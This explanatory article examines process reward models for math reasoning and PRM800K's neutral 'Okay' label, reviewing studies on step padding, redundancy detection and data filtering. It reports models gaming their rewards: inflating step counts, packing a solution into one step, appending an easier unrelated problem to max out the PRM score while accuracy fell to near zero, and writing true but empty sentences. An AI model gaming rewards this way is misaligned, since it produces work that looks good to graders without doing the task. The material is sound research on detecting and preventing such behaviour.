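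Even a small reward for padding can have a large effect, because the training method subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. A failed solution with three bad steps earns 0.4 × 16/19 ≈ 0.34 at 19 steps and 0.4 × 36/39 ≈ 0.37 at 39 steps, a gain of only 0.03. But if all 16 solutions to a hard problem fail this way, half at each length, the long ones end up one standard deviation above average and the short ones one below. That gap is as large as the one between right and wrong answers in a group that is half right, if the reward depends only on the verdict. So the push towards padding is probably strongest on problems the model can't solve.

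The best of the four rewards averaged 44.0% accuracy on three test sets, against about 41% for the next two. It rewarded only the correct steps of above-average solutions and punished only the incorrect steps of below-average ones. But it had the same weakness, and without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions grew even more than before. Rahman and colleagues explain that the PRM had trouble judging very long solutions and marked few of their steps incorrect, so padding raised the score and also made the PRM less reliable.

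With another reward, the opposite happened, and the model learned to pack its whole solution into a single step. Each step received +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps in its solution, so an entirely correct solution received 1 in total whatever its length. The problem came from subtracting the average reward at every step. If that average is 0.1, a correct one-step solution ends up with 0.9, while a correct ten-step solution loses 0.1 ten times and ends up with 0. A neutral label wouldn't have prevented this, because the single step did make progress.

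The crudest exploit in the study appeared when the researchers rewarded only the PRM's final score and didn't restrict the format. The model attempted the problem, then appended a different problem that it could solve. The reward soon reached its maximum while test accuracy fell almost to zero. Every appended line might be true, but PRM800K's labellers would have marked the change of subject Bad rather than Okay, so a neutral label wouldn't cover this case either.

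### A penalty for repeating true sentences

Similar evidence comes from outside math. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, trained small reasoning models to answer questions about a supplied text. If the final answer was right, each sentence of the reasoning earned +1 if the text supported it and −1 otherwise. If the answer was wrong, every sentence got −1. The researchers found that this led the models to write correct but uninformative sentences, which were a safe way to earn +1s.

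To discourage repetition, Nie and colleagues compared each sentence with all the earlier ones and found the most similar. If the similarity was above 0.9 and the sentence was supported, they treated it as a repeat and subtracted 0.2 from its reward. A second repeat of the same earlier sentence lost 0.4, a third 0.6, and so on, but they never let the penalty push a true sentence's reward below 0. The fifth repeat therefore earned 0, the number PRM800K stores for a neutral step, so the method seems to have produced a three-level reward without a three-level label.

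The penalty had a modest effect. Removing it from a model with 1.5 billion parameters lowered average accuracy on five sets of questions from 62.3% to 61.1%, and the share of answers that the text supported from 79.8% to 77.9%. These figures are averages over five runs, and the drops are somewhat larger than chance variation between runs would suggest. On one of the five sets, however, the share of supported answers was slightly higher without the penalty.

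A second, simpler penalty, applied when a model kept repeating the same strings of words, mattered much more. Removing it lowered accuracy to 54.7%. So most of the harm in this experiment seems to have come from literal loops, which a program can detect by counting, and little from sentences that only a reader would recognise as empty. Nie and colleagues don't report how many uninformative sentences the models wrote with and without the first penalty, so it's hard to say how common such sentences were.

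### Can the neutral label find empty steps?

The labels in PRM800K could teach a PRM to recognise correct steps that add nothing. Xia and colleagues tested this with ReasonEval's redundancy score, which is the probability it assigns to a step being neutral. On 150 PRM800K solutions with redundant steps and 150 without, the seven versions of ReasonEval had AUCs between 67.3 and 72.2 for single steps. The two-way PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's automatic labels got 53.0, barely better than guessing.

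The third label therefore adds some information. But the same seven versions had AUCs of 80.0 to 92.8 for finding mistakes, on solutions in an unfamiliar style. The redundancy test was easier in that respect, because its solutions came from the same generator as the training data and were graded by the same pool of labellers.

Better mathematical ability didn't help, either. The version based on Llemma-34B was the best at finding mistakes and the worst at finding redundant steps. Xia and colleagues suggest that the developers of the base models cared more about correct solutions than efficient ones. Inconsistent labels could produce the same pattern. Suppose that a share $a$ of the steps labelled redundant are really useful, and a share $b$ of the others are really redundant. If these mistakes are unrelated to the PRM's scores, a detector whose true AUC is $A$ will get

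$$0.5 + (1 - a - b)(A - 0.5).$$

With $a$ = 0.4 and $b$ = 0.1, even a perfect detector would score only 0.75. Nobody knows the real values of $a$ and $b$, but OpenAI let labellers switch from Great to Okay anywhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰, so these values can't be close to zero.

An AUC of about 70 is too low for penalizing individual steps. If both groups of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a cut-off that catches half of the redundant steps also flags about 23% of the useful ones. Useful steps are much more common, so if one step in ten is redundant, the penalty would hit about four useful steps for every redundant one.

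### Tests with steps that are redundant by design

One way to avoid inconsistent labels is to add redundant steps deliberately. For *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o alter correct solutions from PRM800K in various ways. In 758 of the resulting test cases, GPT-4o inserted steps that could be removed without affecting the solution. These cases have about 15 steps each, two of them redundant. The score combines how well a grader identifies the good steps and the bad steps, and random guessing gets 50.

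On redundancy, people scored 80.2 and the 14 open PRMs averaged 50.5. The 7-billion-parameter ReasonEval scored highest among the open PRMs, at 61.0, and the 34-billion-parameter version scored 54.8. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had the highest overall score among the open PRMs but scored 50.4 on redundancy. A Llemma-based PRM trained on PRM800K, apparently from the work of Sun and colleagues, scored 49.3. ReasonEval learned from the same human labels but kept all three label types, which may explain part of its lead, though the two models also differ in other ways.

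This test counts a redundant step as an error, so a PRM trained to treat neutral steps as correct should accept such steps and score low. Low scores therefore aren't necessarily a failure, but they show that one can't expect an ordinary PRM to discourage padding.

The human result for redundancy was the lowest of the benchmark's nine categories, but several categories about actual mistakes were within two points of it. People seem to recognise redundancy nearly as well as errors when someone has inserted it on purpose. Natural solutions contain more borderline cases, and labellers probably disagree about those.

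*Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026), the study that describes necessity as harder to define consistently than correctness, also avoids asking people which steps are necessary. Its researchers added more than 20,000 inefficient steps of five kinds to solutions of grade-school problems. They then measured what share of the steps each grader would keep:

| Kind of step | ReasonEval-7B | ReasonEval-34B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B |
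|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | 66% | 78% | 84% |
| Paraphrase | 73% | 73% | 89% |
| One step split into several | 79% | 76% | 91% |
| Circular check of a known result | 48% | 38% | 87% |
| True but irrelevant remark | 15% | 3% | 90% |
| Original steps | 96–99% | 91–96% | 95–96% |

The smaller version of ReasonEval rejected 34% of exact duplicates but only about 1% of the original steps in the same solutions, so it clearly responds to repetition. The researchers' conclusion that graders like these are essentially unable to detect inefficiency therefore seems too harsh for ReasonEval. A stricter cut-off might have caught more duplicates without rejecting too many original steps.

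OpenAI's instructions to labellers may explain why ReasonEval found irrelevant remarks so much more easily than word-for-word copies. Labellers had to mark off-topic steps Bad, which is a clearer signal than Okay, and the repetitive steps they saw probably restated the problem more often than they copied a line.

The third row is the most discouraging for anyone who hopes to prevent step inflation with PRM800K's labels. In a typical case, GPT-4o split the single line 10 × 8 = 80 into four steps: identify the 10, identify the 8, multiply them and state the result. Rahman and colleagues' model learned to do essentially the same thing, and both versions of ReasonEval kept more than three-quarters of such steps. Each small step moves the solution forward a little, so it looks less like a neutral step than a copy does.

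CAID, a much smaller tool built by the same researchers, did better on the added steps. It uses a set of rules to measure how similar a step is to the one before it, how relevant it is to the question, and how much it changes the text so far. It kept none of the duplicates and 20% of the split steps. But it also kept only about half of the original, human-written steps unchanged, and marked nearly all the others for merging rather than deletion. It might therefore be useful for editing solutions, but penalizing the steps it flags would work poorly.

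### Using the redundancy score to choose training data

A score too noisy to judge single steps may still help choose whole solutions. Xia and colleagues took 10,000 GPT-3.5-turbo solutions to MATH problems and removed any with a redundancy score above 0.15, a validity score below 0.5, or both. They trained Mistral-7B on the rest and compared it with the same model trained on random selections of equal size.

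| Solutions kept | Share of data | Accuracy on MATH | Accuracy with a random selection | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 22.2% | – | 723 |
| Valid | 76.7% | 22.0% | 20.1% | 700 |
| Not redundant | 71.9% | 21.8% | 20.3% | 682 |
| Valid and not redundant | 56.7% | 22.0% | 20.0% | 701 |

Removing redundant solutions barely lowered accuracy and made the trained model's own solutions about 6% shorter. All three filters beat random selection by 1.5 to 2 points, so the gain in accuracy is probably real. But filtering for validity worked just as well, so the gain can't be attributed specifically to reduced redundancy. Both filters may have improved accuracy by removing messy solutions.

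The redundancy score of the trained model's correct solutions also fell, from 27.4 to 22.1, while filtering for validity alone lowered it only to 26.4. ReasonEval supplied both the filter and the measurement, which makes the drop less impressive. If it misclassifies some useful habit as redundant, the filter would remove the habit and the score would still improve.

### Steps that look empty but help

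Restating a problem can help by putting the conditions next to the working, where a reader can check them. A plan or a reminder may also change what a language model writes next, because the model bases each new line on the text so far. Penalizing every neutral step could therefore make solutions worse.

*Valid ≠ Necessary* reports an experiment in which researchers deleted some of the steps from Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to grade-school problems and had the model work out the answer again from what was left. Accuracy with the full solutions was 82.0%.

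| Steps deleted | Share of steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 82.0% |
| Very similar to the previous step | 15% | 84.5% |
| Also irrelevant or wordy steps | 22% | 84.5% |
| Also steps that barely changed the text's meaning | 73% | 76.7% |
| Random steps | 30% | 76.9% |
| Random steps | 50% | 66.7% |

Deleting near-copies did not lower accuracy and may have raised it. Deleting the steps that seemed to make little progress lowered accuracy by 5.4 points compared with the full solutions, so the argument needed some of them. But they mattered less than the average step, since removing 73% of the steps this way lowered accuracy about as much as removing 30% at random. Merging low-progress steps instead of deleting them brought accuracy back up to 81.1% with 31% fewer tokens.

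These results favour penalising steps that repeat a fact, but not steps that make progress too slowly. PRM800K's neutral label doesn't separate the two, since labellers gave both a 0.

The experiment shows only whether a finished solution still supports its answer without certain lines. The model had those lines in its context when it wrote the rest of the solution, so a restatement could have helped it find the right method even if the finished solution doesn't need it. Testing this would require preventing the model from writing such lines and checking whether it solves fewer problems. The experiment also doesn't measure whether people find the shortened solutions easier to follow.

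Nie and colleagues designed their penalty with a similar risk in mind. They considered penalising a sentence for every earlier sentence it resembled, but decided that in long reasoning this would repeatedly punish useful sentences that were related to earlier ones. They therefore compared each sentence only with its closest match.

Plans are the hardest case for a penalty based on the neutral label. Lightman and colleagues print two GPT-4 solutions to a problem about factoring x⁸ + 3x⁴ − 4. The correct one opens with the observation that all the powers are even, which suggests the substitution made in the next line. The incorrect one opens with a remark that factoring "can be a tricky task". Under OpenAI's instructions, the remark would be Okay and the observation probably Great, since setting a direction counts as insight. But the labeller of the problem about 20! and 200,000 gave a 0 to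 the plan of factoring both numbers, which was the right method. Taking away reward for every 0 would discourage a generator from writing down such plans.
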